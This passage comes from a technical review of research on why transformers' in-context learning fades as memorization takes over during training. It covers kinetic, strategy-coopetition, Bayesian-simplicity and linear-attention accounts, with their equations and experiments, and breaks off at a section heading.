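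Turnbull and Simon argue that the general rule fades in the regression task because it is an unfinished version of the memorizing one. They write the memorizing predictor as a sum of polynomial terms, which their models learn roughly in order of degree. The first term predicts from the average training task. The third-degree terms estimate the current task from the examples in the prompt, and they also work for new tasks. Higher-degree terms depend on finer statistics of the $K$ training tasks and pull the prediction towards the nearest training task. In a random-feature network, the error on new tasks fell as the third-degree terms developed, after about $10^5$ to $10^6$ training prompts, and rose again after about $10^7$.

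To see whether transformers do the same, they trained 12-layer networks on sets of 256 tasks that had the same mean and covariance but differed mainly in their kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic. All the networks first approached the general rule. Reducing the kurtosis to 0.3 times its usual value delayed memorization, and with no kurtosis the network kept generalizing until training ended. The number of tasks alone therefore doesn't determine when in-context learning fades. A kinetic account could accommodate this result if some sets of 256 tasks take longer to memorize than others, but it would not have predicted which ones. Turnbull and Simon's analysis covers only regression with Gaussian inputs, and they leave open whether it extends to other tasks.

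The evidence that faster memorization means faster fading is also mixed. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 12-layer network with one that applied the same four layers three times and another that grew from four layers to twelve by copying them. Both alternatives memorized less and kept more of their in-context learning, as a race would suggest. But Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks, even though these were better at memorizing. They take this as a sign that the two strategies compete for space in the vectors passed between layers, a competition the reduced model leaves out. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports results that also don't fit the reduced model's division of labour. In a network with no MLP, in-context learning gives way to a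 hybrid strategy, but it persists if the query image exactly matches one in the prompt.

### Resetting the embeddings

If stored associations displace in-context learning, periodically erasing them should preserve it. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, tested this by periodically erasing token embeddings, the vectors a network learns for each token in its vocabulary. They studied what they call structural in-context learning, a demanding form in which the network must succeed even when a token's embedding is random and so carries no stored information. Similarly, a reader can tell from the position of "gluck" in "the gluck is wug" that it is a noun.

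A model's ability to learn in context with unfamiliar tokens can fade during training. In MultiBERTs, a set of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training, a classifier predicted the part of speech of random tokens from the models' internal vectors. Its accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. Small transformers trained on an artificial noun-adjective task also lost the ability. L2 regularization did not preserve it, and it could vanish while the network still learned in context with familiar tokens.

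Active forgetting, which resets the whole embedding matrix to random values every 1,000 steps, preserved structural in-context learning. Accuracy on unseen tokens became nearly perfect for every token distribution tested. But the network could no longer store information in its embeddings, so Anand and colleagues also tried temporary forgetting, in which the resets stop after an initial period. With 10,000 tokens in a steep Zipf distribution ($\alpha = 1.5$), the network then memorized the common tokens and still used the context for rare and unseen ones. A longer period of resets made it rely more on context, while a short one only sometimes preserved structural in-context learning.

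GPT-2 large, which had already finished training, was fine-tuned for 2,000 steps. In each batch, random vectors replaced about 10% of the tokens, and the original embeddings were restored after every step. This procedure substantially raised the model's accuracy on syllogisms containing an unseen token, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it low.

These results are consistent with a race, since each reset brings back the error that memorization had removed and leaves the attention layers intact. But resets also train the network on random embeddings, which would otherwise appear only in the test, and that alone could explain the improvement.

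A follow-up study found a more specific reason for the failure on unseen tokens. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained 10-layer transformers on logic problems and kept 100 tokens out of the training data. The embeddings of these tokens converged to nearly the same vector, so the network could hardly tell them apart. The researchers prove that, under gradient descent with weight decay $\lambda$ and step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the distance between the output vectors of two unseen tokens by at most

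$$1 - \eta\,(\lambda - r^2 p),$$

where $r$ bounds the length of the network's final internal vector and $p$ is the highest probability that the network still gives either token on the training data. As the network learns never to produce these tokens, $p$ approaches zero and the vectors draw together. Weight decay thus contributes to this failure, although it helped in-context learning persist in the experiments of Singh and colleagues.

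The benefit of temporary forgetting did not last in the standard architecture, where performance on unseen tokens collapsed once Lazić and colleagues stopped the resets. When they added attention heads that pass input embeddings directly to the output, performance held up for all but the smallest training vocabulary, even though the embeddings of unseen tokens again became very similar. Freezing the embeddings at their random starting values worked in both architectures, but it prevents a network from storing anything useful in them.

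## When memorization and in-context learning share parts

In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, the MLP and the attention head each add their own score to the answer, so one can affect the other only by removing the error the other learns from. This assumption fails in the network that Singh and colleagues describe in *Strategy Coopetition* (2025), where the circuit that learns in context and the circuit that answers from memory both need the same second-layer attention heads. Progress in one can therefore speed up the other as well as hold it back.

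### A hybrid strategy takes over

The network has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. It trains on the handwritten characters of the earlier experiments, with flips and rotations that bring the number of classes to $K = 12{,}800$. Each class has 20 images and its own label, which stays fixed throughout training. A prompt shows two labelled images and then a query image, and one of the two always belongs to the query's class. With words standing in for characters, a training prompt might be:

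> fig 24, oak 37, fig ?

The two figs are usually different drawings of the same character. The network can copy the label beside the first fig or rely on a stored association between figs and 24.

Four kinds of test prompt tell the strategies apart:

| Test | Prompt | Answer by copying (ICL) | Answer by choosing the stored label from those shown (CIWL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | fig 0, oak 1, fig ? | 0 | A guess |
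| CIWL | elm 24, oak 37, fig ? | A guess | 24 |
| Flip | fig 37, oak 24, fig ? | 37 | 24 |
| IWL | elm 51, oak 37, fig ? | Wrong | Wrong |

In the IWL test, a network succeeds only if it can produce 24 without seeing it in the prompt, and chance accuracy is 1 in 12,800. In the other tests, the researchers compare the network's scores for only the two labels shown, so chance is one half. Accuracy on the Flip test is 1 under pure ICL and 0 under pure CIWL, so it shows which strategy dominates.

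In-context learning appeared first and dominated early. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and accuracy on the Flip test fell from its peak towards zero. At the end of training, the network scored 98.7% on the CIWL test but had learned almost nothing that the IWL test could detect. In a run 16 times as long, IWL accuracy was 0.08%, ten times chance but still negligible.

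The final strategy is therefore context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), in which a stored association selects one of the labels in the prompt. This also helps explain the low IWL scores in the first experiments on transience, where the networks had stored associations but the test prompts did not include the labels they needed to choose from.

Choosing between two labels requires a much less precise memory than naming one of 12,800. When Singh and colleagues removed every attention head from the trained network, leaving only the direct path from the query's embedding to the output, the network ranked the right label above a random one 62% of the time. Removing the direct path and keeping the heads lowered accuracy on the CIWL test by only two percentage points, so the heads account for nearly all of the accuracy on that test.

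### One second layer for two strategies

In the induction circuit, first-layer heads copy information about each image onto the label token that follows it, and second-layer heads match the query against that information. The CIWL circuit uses the same second-layer heads, but its first-layer heads attend from each label token to itself instead of to the image before it, so what they write there can depend only on the label. Singh and colleagues believe these heads write a learned stand-in for the images of that class, though they could not verify this directly. If so, the second layer looks for the label token whose information best matches the query throughout training, but that information comes from the image in the prompt early on and from the weights later.

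The researchers tested this account by combining weights from different stages of one training run. First, they gave saved copies of the network from throughout training the second layer and output weights from the end. After the initial plateau, the altered networks behaved almost exactly like the originals. They even learned in context at the stages when the originals had, although their second layer came from a network that no longer did. Next, the researchers combined the embeddings and first layer from one moment with second layers from later moments. The combined networks behaved as the original had at the earlier moment. The switch from ICL to CIWL therefore takes place in the first layer.

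A one-layer network learned CIWL as well as the two-layer network did, but it never learned in context. In the two-layer network, however, the second-layer heads depend heavily on the first layer. Cutting the first layer's contribution to what these heads match against reduced accuracy on the CIWL test from 98.7% to 57.5%, and cutting its contribution to what they copy reduced it to 59.3%. An induction circuit has the same two dependencies, as one would expect if CIWL developed using the same heads.

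### How memorization can help

Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning formed later when there was nothing to memorize. They trained a new network on ICL-only data, in which each class received a new random label in every prompt. The network got stuck on a long plateau, guessing between the two labels shown. On the ordinary data, with fixed labels, in-context learning had appeared early. If the circuits were independent, in-context learning would have formed soonest on the ICL-only data.

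They then repeated the ICL-only training with the second layer and output weights fixed at their final values from the ordinary run. This time in-context learning emerged quickly. But the network had learned in context for a while during the ordinary run, so the fixed weights might have kept traces of that phase.

To rule this out, the researchers trained another network only on prompts like those of the CIWL test. The correct label is always present in such prompts, but no image matches the query, so in-context learning is useless. They took second-layer and output weights from different points in this run, fixed them in a new network, and trained the other weights on ICL-only data. In-context learning formed only with weights taken between 9.8 and 31.5 million sequences into the run. Singh and colleagues suspect that later weights had become too specialized for CIWL.

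Memorization can therefore build parts that an induction circuit can use. It is less clear how much it contributes in ordinary training, where in-context learning is present after about 3 million sequences, well before weights from the CIWL-only run become useful. The two runs use different data, so their sequence counts may not be directly comparable. Both strategies may also shape the second layer from the start and together build it faster than either would alone.

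In the same network, in-context learning (ICL) seems to have had little net effect on when CIWL formed. When the researchers prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, ICL never appeared, but CIWL formed at nearly the usual time. This is puzzling because gradient suppression suggests that CIWL should have formed sooner, with no induction circuit removing its error. The absence of ICL may have slowed the development of the second layer but left more of the error signal for CIWL, so that the two effects cancelled. Alternatively, ICL may leave so much error when matching different drawings of a character that it never slowed CIWL much.

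Once CIWL is complete, in-context learning does not appear. Singh and colleagues took networks from various points in the CIWL-only run and kept training them on ordinary data. Networks from early in the run learned in context for a time before CIWL took over again, but networks from later in the run never learned in context.

Gradient suppression predicts this result, because a finished CIWL circuit leaves little error to learn from. Specialization could also contribute, since second-layer weights from late in training had failed to support in-context learning even on ICL-only data, where the error was large. The two experiments are not quite comparable, because the second layer was fixed in one and could adapt in the other.

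The number of classes affects the outcome in the direction expected from a race. With 1,600 classes of five images each, in-context learning did not emerge, and the researchers suggest that CIWL formed too quickly. With 1,600 classes of 20 images each, in-context learning appeared briefly but never dominated.

These results come from a small network in which the induction circuit is unusually hard to form. In-context learning appeared only with learned position vectors, not with sinusoidal or rotary encoding. Help from a shared layer may matter less in networks where the induction circuit forms easily. Adding MLPs gave similar results in the main setting, but with five images per class, in-context learning faded and then returned, so it was unclear which strategy would eventually dominate.

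### A model with shared factors

Singh and colleagues summarize these interactions in a model that learns four vectors. It extends the product of three vectors from their earlier study, which showed why a circuit with several necessary parts forms suddenly. The loss is

$$
L = (E_{\mathrm{ICL}}+\mu)\,E_{\mathrm{CIWL}}+\kappa\,C .
$$

The vector $\mathbf a$ represents the first-layer step that ICL needs, and $\mathbf d$ represents the one that CIWL needs. Both strategies use $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$, which represent the second layer. The error $E_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ is the sum of the squared differences between all products of one number each from $\mathbf a$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ and the corresponding products of the vectors' target values. $E_{\mathrm{CIWL}}$ is defined the same way, with $\mathbf d$ in place of $\mathbf a$. The conflict term $C$ is the sum of the squares of all products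 of one number from $\mathbf a$ and one from $\mathbf d$. The offset $\mu$ gives CIWL a long-run advantage, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the two uses of the first layer conflict.

The dynamics are easier to follow if each vector is a single number with a target of 1:

$$
L = \big[(1-abc)^2+\mu\big](1-dbc)^2+\kappa a^2d^2 .
$$

Leaving the conflict term aside, gradient descent pushes $a$ and $d$ upward with strengths

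$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{push on } a &= 2bc\,(1-abc)\,(1-dbc)^2,\\
\text{push on } d &= 2bc\,(1-dbc)\,\big[(1-abc)^2+\mu\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

Both contain the factor $bc$. If CIWL's progress increases $b$ and $c$, $a$ learns faster too. This is the cooperation.

The remaining factors produce gradient suppression. Suppose $\mu = 0.1$. As ICL goes from absent to complete, the square bracket falls from 1.1 to 0.1, so the gradient on $d$ drops to one eleventh of what it would otherwise be. Because it stays above zero, CIWL keeps developing slowly. If CIWL is complete instead, $1-dbc$ is zero and so is the gradient on $a$, which matches the failure of in-context learning to appear after CIWL.

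The offset also explains why ICL fades. The loss is still $\mu$ when ICL is complete and CIWL is absent, but it is zero when CIWL is complete and $a=0$. So $d$ keeps growing, and the conflict term pushes $a$ back towards zero as it does. In the transformer, the corresponding conflict is that a first-layer head cannot attend fully to both the previous token and the current one.

In the simulation, $\mu$ and $\kappa$ are both 0.1. The vectors $\mathbf a$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ have 20 numbers each and $\mathbf d$ has 160, which makes CIWL the slower strategy. The researchers scale the loss by the size of each table, so the gradient on each number in $\mathbf d$ is roughly an eighth of the gradient on a number in $\mathbf a$. In most of 12 random seeds, ICL's loss fell quickly and later rose again. In some seeds, neither strategy left the initial plateau before the simulation ended.

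Singh and colleagues chose these settings to make a fast strategy lose to a slow one, so the rise and fall of ICL in the simulation is weak support for the model. A detail they had not aimed for is more persuasive. Just as ICL neared completion in the simulation, CIWL's loss rose briefly before falling again, and they then found a similar bump in the real transformer's loss on the CIWL test. They suspect that the conflict over the first layer causes the bump, but do not claim to understand it fully.

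### Exact copies make in-context learning last

The model also predicts that the faster strategy wins permanently if $\mu = 0$. In that case, a complete ICL circuit brings the loss to zero, so the loss no longer pushes $d$ away from zero and the conflict term drives it back. Simulations without the offset matched this prediction.

To get the same outcome in a transformer, Singh and colleagues needed data on which copying is as accurate as memory. They reasoned that ICL was at a disadvantage because it had to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, while CIWL could match it to a label that never varied. They therefore made the relevant image in each prompt an exact copy of the query. Every class still had 20 images, so the associations to be stored did not change.

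In-context learning now persisted in the small network, where accuracy on the Flip test rose towards 1 and stayed there. The researchers then made the same change in the 12-layer transformer from the original work on transience. This transformer has MLPs, and its prompts contain eight labelled images, three of which were now copies of the query. In-context learning showed no sign of decline over about 400 million training sequences. Without the change, the 12-layer network had only partly lost it by then, so the comparison shows a clear difference in that period but cannot establish that in-context learning would last indefinitely.

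This experiment suggests a way to reconcile the conflicting evidence on weight decay. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the prompt always contains an exact copy of the query item, so copying can be as accurate as memorizing. In their reduced model, in-context learning fades only with weight decay on the attention head. When the images vary, copying leaves some error, which could give memorization a long-run advantage even without weight decay, as in the original experiments by Singh and colleagues. In the regression and Markov-chain tasks, memorization has such an advantage from the start. The offset $\mu$ can represent any of these disadvantages of in-context learning, although nobody has measured it in a trained transformer.

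### Several possible induction heads

Induction circuits can also compete with one another. Musat and colleagues studied this in a transformer with three layers and one head per layer. All tokens were rare, so there was nothing to memorize. Three layers allow three arrangements of the previous-token and matching steps:

| Circuit | Previous-token step | Matching step | Starting conditions that favour it |
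|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Strong matching in both 1–2 and 2–3 |
| 1–3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Stronger matching in 1–2 |
| 2–3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Strong matching in 2–3 |

The researchers varied the initial strengths of the matching steps in the 1–2 and 2–3 circuits between 0 and 0.6 and set everything else to zero. They trained several thousand networks, then found which circuit won in each by keeping one circuit at a time and measuring the loss.

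The starting strength of a circuit's own parts explains when the 2–3 circuit wins, but not when the others do. The 1–3 circuit benefits from a strong matching step that belongs to the 1–2 circuit, and the 1–2 circuit seems to need both itself and its rival, the 2–3 circuit, to start out strong.

Musat and colleagues explain the pattern by what each circuit needs each layer to do. The 1–2 and 1–3 circuits both use layer 1 for the previous-token step and do their matching in different layers, so they can grow together. A strong matching step in the 1–2 circuit presumably makes the previous-token step in layer 1 useful sooner, which also helps 1–3. The 2–3 circuit conflicts with 1–2 because it needs layer 2 for the previous-token step, while 1–2 needs that layer for matching. It also conflicts with 1–3 in layer 3, where 2–3 has to match against information from layer 2 and 1–3 against information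 from layer 1. These two circuits conflict even though they read their answers from layer 3 in the same way, so sharing one part does not guarantee that circuits help each other form.

The boundaries between winning regions fit this explanation. They are sharp between the 2–3 circuit and each of its rivals, where a small change in the starting weights changes which circuit wins, but blurred between 1–2 and 1–3. The explanation may also account for the odd requirement of the 1–2 circuit, since a strong start for 2–3 holds back 1–3, which would otherwise take over. The researchers offer this as a plausible reading of the map and of 12 training runs they plotted in detail.

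The experiment trains only seven parameters and gives each layer a single head, which makes conflict hard to avoid. With more heads, different circuits can occupy the same layer. Singh and colleagues analyzed a network with eight heads per layer in 2024. Three of its first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. The induction heads added to one another's output. The strongest reached about 98% accuracy alone, and the others together reached about the same accuracy without it. The second induction head to form in the full network was among the slower ones when trained alone, so the first head may have helped it.

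Having many heads also makes the outcome depend less on which heads start well. In the CIWL study, Singh and colleagues identified the three first-layer heads behind in-context learning and retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads switched off. Other heads took over, and in-context learning appeared only slightly later.

Different kinds of layers compete in a similar way. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that when a network combines attention and recurrent layers, whichever kind is first to learn to retrieve information from the prompt weakens the signal the other kind would use to learn retrieval.

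### What sharing changes in the theory

Memorization can suppress the induction circuit's gradient even when the two circuits share parts, because success by either strategy lowers $1-p$, the factor that scales the gradient to every weight. The gradient also depends on how much a weight changes its circuit's score. For the induction circuit, this second factor depends only on the circuit's own progress if the circuits are independent, but it can also grow as memorization progresses if they share parts. Memorization may therefore speed up the induction circuit at first, by improving the shared layer while most of the error remains, and suppress it later, when the error is nearly gone. A finished memorizing circuit can still keep in-context learning from forming, but it no longer follows that memorization slows the induction circuit at every stage.

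The condition for generalizing, $t_{\mathrm{ICL}} < I_K(\infty)$, needs a larger change. Nguyen and Reddy could measure each side of this inequality with the other strategy absent. In the network of Singh and colleagues, the same procedure would give a misleading formation time, because in-context learning forms much more slowly on ICL-only data than on ordinary data. The condition could then predict memorization when the network learns in context first. A correct formation time would have to include the help from memorization, so it would depend on $K$. The memorization time would also need a new definition, since the network has to learn only enough to choose among the labels in the prompt.

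This does not undermine the measured relation between $K^*$ and $N$ in the item-label task. Each item and its label share a token in that task, so the induction circuit needs no previous-token step and the two strategies have no first layer to compete for. The predicted and measured exponents agree, which suggests that any other sharing has little effect before the circuit forms. The exponent has not been tested in a two-layer network with CIWL.

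The two theories also differ on how in-context learning fades. In Nguyen and Reddy's reduced model, the copy strength shrinks. In Singh and colleagues' network, copying continues, but the first layer changes what the second layer matches against, so restoring an earlier first layer is enough to bring back in-context learning.

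## Explanations based on simplicity rather than speed

In a kinetic account, the outcome depends on how the two solutions form. Other researchers compare the finished solutions, weighing how well each fits the training data against how complicated it is. The in-context rule is the same for any number of training items $K$, while the memorizing solution needs a table that grows with $K$. If training favours simple solutions at first and accurate ones later, a network should learn in context early and memorize afterwards, whether or not the two solutions interfere with each other.

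### A weighted average of two predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Daniel Wurgaft, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, expresses this idea as a formula. The researchers trained transformers on linear regression, a noisy version of the item-label task, and balls drawn from one of $K$ urns. The urn task is the same as the topic task, with urns in place of topics and balls in place of words.

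Each task has two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor $M$ knows the $K$ training tasks and works out which of them probably produced the prompt. The generalizing predictor $G$ knows only the distribution from which those tasks came. Wurgaft and colleagues propose that the network's prediction is a mixture of the two,

$$p_{\text{net}} = q\,p_M + (1-q)\,p_G, \qquad q = \sigma(\eta),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\eta$ is the log-odds in favour of memorizing:

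$$\eta(t,K) = \gamma\,t^{1-a}\,\Delta L(K) \;-\; \ln 2\,\bigl[D_M(K)^{b} - D_G^{\,b}\bigr].$$

The first term is the evidence from training. $\Delta L(K)$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training distribution. An ideal Bayesian learner would add this amount to the log-odds with every new sequence, so its evidence would grow in proportion to $t$. Neural networks use their data less efficiently. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a network's loss approaches its final value as $t^{-a}$, and adding up these improvements gives an effective number of sequences proportional to $t^{1-a}$. The constant $\gamma$ sets the scale. In the derivation it includes the predictor's own loss, which varies with $K$, but the fit treats it as fixed.

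The second term penalizes complexity. $D_M$ and $D_G$ are description lengths, the number of bits in the shortest program that implements each predictor. A standard prior gives a program of length $D$ a probability of $2^{-D}$, and the exponent $b$ allows for the difference between what is complex for a computer program and what is complex for a transformer. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers estimated each length by compressing the predictor's code, together with any table it needs, with four ordinary compression programs and taking the smallest result.

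Suppose $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.05$, $a = 0.5$ and the complexity term is 10. The log-odds are then $0.05\sqrt{t} - 10$, which reach zero at $t = 40{,}000$. The memorizing predictor's weight in the network is 5% at $t = 20{,}000$ and 98% at $t = 80{,}000$.

Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the time at which in-context learning fades:

$$t_{\text{fade}}(K) = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\bigl[D_M(K)^{b} - D_G^{\,b}\bigr]}{\gamma\,\Delta L(K)}\right]^{1/(1-a)}.$$

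As $K$ grows, the table gets longer and the numerator rises. The denominator falls, because a large random set of tasks covers the space of possible tasks more densely, so knowing the exact set helps less. Because the outer exponent is greater than one, it magnifies both changes. In the example, doubling the complexity term multiplies the fading time by four.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the fading time should grow faster than linearly with $K$, but the formula alone does not guarantee this. If the table's length is proportional to $K$ and $\Delta L$ stays fixed, the fading time grows as $K^{b/(1-a)}$, which is faster than linear only when $a + b > 1$. Otherwise the prediction holds only if $\Delta L$ shrinks fast enough. In the urn task, the measured times grew faster than linearly. The researchers trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million steps with 512, and the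 last two measured points deviated from the prediction because the networks moved towards memorization more slowly than expected.

The formula also suggests a possible explanation for the diversity threshold. If $\Delta L$ becomes tiny, the fading time can exceed any practical training run, so the network will seem to have settled permanently on the general rule. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks kept drifting slowly towards memorization even with many urns. They present this as evidence against the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, further training only brings the network closer to the general solution.

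### How good the fit is

To compare the formula with real networks, the researchers measured relative distance, which is 0 when the network's outputs match the generalizing predictor and 1 when they match the memorizing one. Each map of this distance over training time and $K$ covers 11 training runs. The researchers fitted three free parameters, $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$, to 80% of each map's grid and kept the rest for testing.

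The 72 maps varied in context length, number of dimensions and MLP width. The mixture predicted the networks' outputs closely, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression, 92% agreement in classification, and a rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task. The predicted weight $q$ correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the measured relative distance in all three tasks.

Few theories of training describe so much behaviour with so few parameters, but the fit leaves out the earliest part of training. At $t = 0$ the formula gives nearly all the weight to the generalizing predictor, which would mean an untrained network could already learn in context. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only after the network's outputs are close to some mixture of the two predictors. The excluded period contains the plateau and the sudden drop that $t_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ measures. The formula therefore describes how a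 network moves from one working solution to another, and the fit cannot test a theory of how long the induction circuit takes to form.

### Complexity measured in the weights

Carroll and colleagues reach a similar trade-off without assuming a prior over programs. They use a result from Bayesian statistics about the probability of different regions of weight space after $n$ training examples. For the regions around the memorizing and generalizing solutions, it gives

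$$\log\frac{P_M}{P_G} \approx n\,(L_G - L_M) - (\Lambda_M - \Lambda_G)\log n,$$

where $L$ is the loss of each solution and $\Lambda$ is its local learning coefficient. This coefficient works like a count of parameters that leaves out those the network can change without harm. A solution with a small $\Lambda$ has many neighbours that do almost as well, so it fills more of the weight space.

Evidence grows in proportion to $n$ and the penalty only as $\log n$, so the more accurate solution is eventually favored. With a loss gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 50, this happens at about 54,500 examples. When $K$ is small, the memorizing solution is both more accurate and simpler, so training should go straight to it. When $K$ is intermediate, it is more accurate but more complex, so training should approach the general rule first. When $K$ is large, the accuracy gap is so small that the switch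 comes too late to observe.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on regression with eight-dimensional inputs. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended near the memorizing predictor, and those trained on at least 362 tasks ended near ridge regression. To compare how the networks changed during training, the researchers included one common task in every training set and tracked each network's outputs on it. As the number of tasks, $K$, rose towards the threshold between these outcomes, the networks that ended up memorizing came closer to the general rule along the way.

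They estimated $\Lambda$ by making small random changes to a trained network's weights and measuring how much the loss rose. For networks that had memorized, the estimate increased with $K$ and passed that of the general solution around the values of $K$ where the detour began. Beyond 32 tasks it unexpectedly stopped increasing, possibly because those networks memorized incompletely. The method is also limited to finished networks. At any one $K$, a finished network has only one of the two solutions, so the comparison combines memorizing networks from small training sets with generalizing networks from large ones.

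More fundamentally, the theorem describes Bayesian sampling, whereas transformers learn by gradient descent. Carroll and colleagues use it as a guide to what a theory of training might look like. They also point out that it predicts an eventual switch at every finite $K$, while their networks above the threshold never switched away from the general rule. They suggest that these networks may have trained too briefly, lacked capacity or lost the ability to learn.

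### Simplicity as a number of things to learn

Cagnetta and Christensen count parameters instead of using description lengths or fitted constants. Their scales for the topic task, given earlier, follow from the familiar statistical rule that estimating $P$ free parameters from $m$ observations gives an excess loss of about $P/2m$.

Let the training corpus contain $W$ words in total, from a vocabulary of $V$ words. Each of the $K$ topics then supplies about $W/K$ words, from which the learner must estimate $V-1$ free probabilities. Its excess loss is

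$$\frac{V-1}{2\,(W/K)} = \frac{K(V-1)}{2W}.$$

Cagnetta and Christensen derive the same law from the information that one more document adds about the topics. No learner of any architecture can do better on average over random topics. Memorizing is therefore worthwhile only when $W$ is well above $KV$.

The in-context rule predicts each word in proportion to its count in the prompt plus one. It is a linear map from $V$ counts to $V$ probabilities, so learning its $V^2$ coefficients adds about $V^2/2W$ to the loss per word. The rule becomes useful once this added loss drops below $G$, the rule's gain per word over guessing uniformly.

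With a vocabulary of 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, $G$ is about 0.23, so the counting rule becomes available after roughly 2,200 training words. The scale for memorizing is $KV \approx 16{,}400$ words. Between these two training-set sizes, a network should treat familiar and new topics alike. With four times as many topics, this range would still start at 2,200 words but extend to about 65,500.

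In the one-layer transformers, the loss on new topics started to rise at about the same value of $W/KV$ for corpora with different vocabularies and numbers of topics. The transformers needed a sample proportional to $K$, while classical methods that recover the topics from the statistics of word pairs or larger groups need one that grows at least as fast as $K^2$.

These experiments vary the size of the corpus, and each network could go through its corpus many times. They show how much data each solution needs, but Cagnetta and Christensen leave open how training proceeds. If every training step uses new documents, their limit on data also limits speed, because a network cannot memorize the topics before it has seen about $KV$ words. This gives a derivation of how memorization slows down as $K$ grows in the topic task, which Nguyen and Reddy lacked for their own task.

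The same argument does not work in the item-label task. Each prompt shows 100 labels, so an ideal learner could learn all 10,000 labels from about 1,000 prompts. The time an MLP takes to store them must come mostly from gradient descent.

### The general rule as an unfinished memory

In the accounts so far, two solutions compete. Turnbull and Simon argue that in linear regression the memorizing predictor is the only solution, and that the network passes through the general rule on the way to it.

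In their polynomial expansion of the memorizing predictor, the third-degree terms give an approximate version of the general rule. Let $x_i$ be the inputs in the prompt, each with $d$ components, $y_i$ their outputs and $x_q$ the new input. If the training tasks average to zero and vary equally in all directions, the main third-degree term is

$$\hat y = \frac{d}{N+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

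Each output $y_i$ is the dot product of $x_i$ with a hidden task vector, plus noise. Inputs that point along the task vector tend to get large positive outputs, and inputs that point the opposite way tend to get large negative ones. Summing the inputs weighted by their outputs therefore gives a vector roughly along the task vector. On average, the term recovers a fraction $N/(N+d+1)$ of the task vector, or 64% for $N=16$ examples in $d=8$ dimensions.

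The low-degree terms contain only the mean and covariance of the training tasks, while the higher-degree terms, which produce memorization, contain their skewness, kurtosis and further statistics. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so for tasks drawn afresh from a Gaussian, the higher-degree terms only add corrections to the general rule.

A finite set of $K$ random tasks is never exactly Gaussian, but its deviations shrink as $1/\sqrt{K}$. With more tasks, the memorizing terms are therefore smaller, and the network learns them later. In Turnbull and Simon's account, task diversity matters because it makes the training set look more Gaussian, and fading occurs when the network stops underfitting.

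They tested this in an extreme case with only four training tasks in three dimensions, chosen to average to zero and vary equally in all directions. They used a random-feature network, in which training adjusts only the weights that combine the fixed features. The network began to fit the third-degree term after about a million prompts and predicted new tasks almost perfectly once it had learned that term. It still had not memorized the four tasks after about 800 million prompts. This was a single run with a long context of 96 examples, a length that makes the third-degree term nearly exact.

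The result is a problem for the Bayesian formula. A table of four tasks contains only twelve numbers, so it is very simple by description length, yet it was very hard for this network to learn. The transformer experiment with 256 tasks raises a similar problem, because memorization came later as Turnbull and Simon reduced the kurtosis, even though the tables all had the same number of entries. Wurgaft and colleagues could answer that fixed features make memorizing harder in a way that their exponent $b$ should reflect, or that the task sets differ in $\Delta L$. But then description length would explain less than the good fits suggest, and what counts as simple would depend on the learner.

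The fading of in-context learning in fixed-feature networks does not show that transformers lack circuits, but it makes fading alone poor evidence for them.

### A transition without training time

One widely studied model can learn little beyond the third-degree term. In linear attention, the products between tokens serve directly as attention weights, without the softmax that lets an ordinary head concentrate on one token. In Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, the essential part of the prediction is

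$$\hat y \propto x_q^{\top}\,\Gamma \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,x_i,$$

where $\Gamma$ is a matrix of about $d^2$ trainable numbers. The researchers solve directly for the weights that minimize the training loss with a small penalty on their size. No path of training enters the calculation, so speed cannot affect the result.

A sharp transition still appears. Lu and colleagues let the input dimension, the context length and the number of tasks grow together, with the number of training sequences growing as $d^2$. They measure the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. For long contexts, ample data and noiseless outputs, the gap approaches

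$$1 - \frac{K}{d}\ \text{ for } K<d, \qquad 0\ \text{ for } K>d,$$

in units of the variance of the outputs. The formula has a simple geometric reading. Fewer than $d$ task vectors cannot span all $d$ directions, and the training data give the network no reason to predict anything along the missing ones. A new task has on average a share $1-K/d$ of its squared length there. Once $K$ exceeds $d$, no direction is missing.

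This resembles the capacity account, since the outcome depends on what the best available weights can do, not on how the network reached them. But $\Gamma$ does not fill up as $K$ grows. Turnbull and Simon, and Cagnetta and Christensen, point out that linear attention cannot represent the full memorizing predictor, so it cannot show in-context learning giving way to memorization. For a small training set, it stores the subspace in which the tasks lie.

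Lu and colleagues set out to explain the threshold that Raventós and colleagues had found in transformers, and they report that the number of tasks a full transformer needs to generalize also scales with $d$. But in the regression experiments of Carroll and colleagues, where $d$ was 8, networks still memorized 128 tasks, sixteen times the threshold for linear attention. The theory assumes large $d$, so 8 may be too small for a fair comparison. Still, the training tasks seem to need to cover all directions before a network can generalize in this setting, though that alone does not explain why a network able to memorize would generalize instead.

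### Where simplicity and speed predict different things

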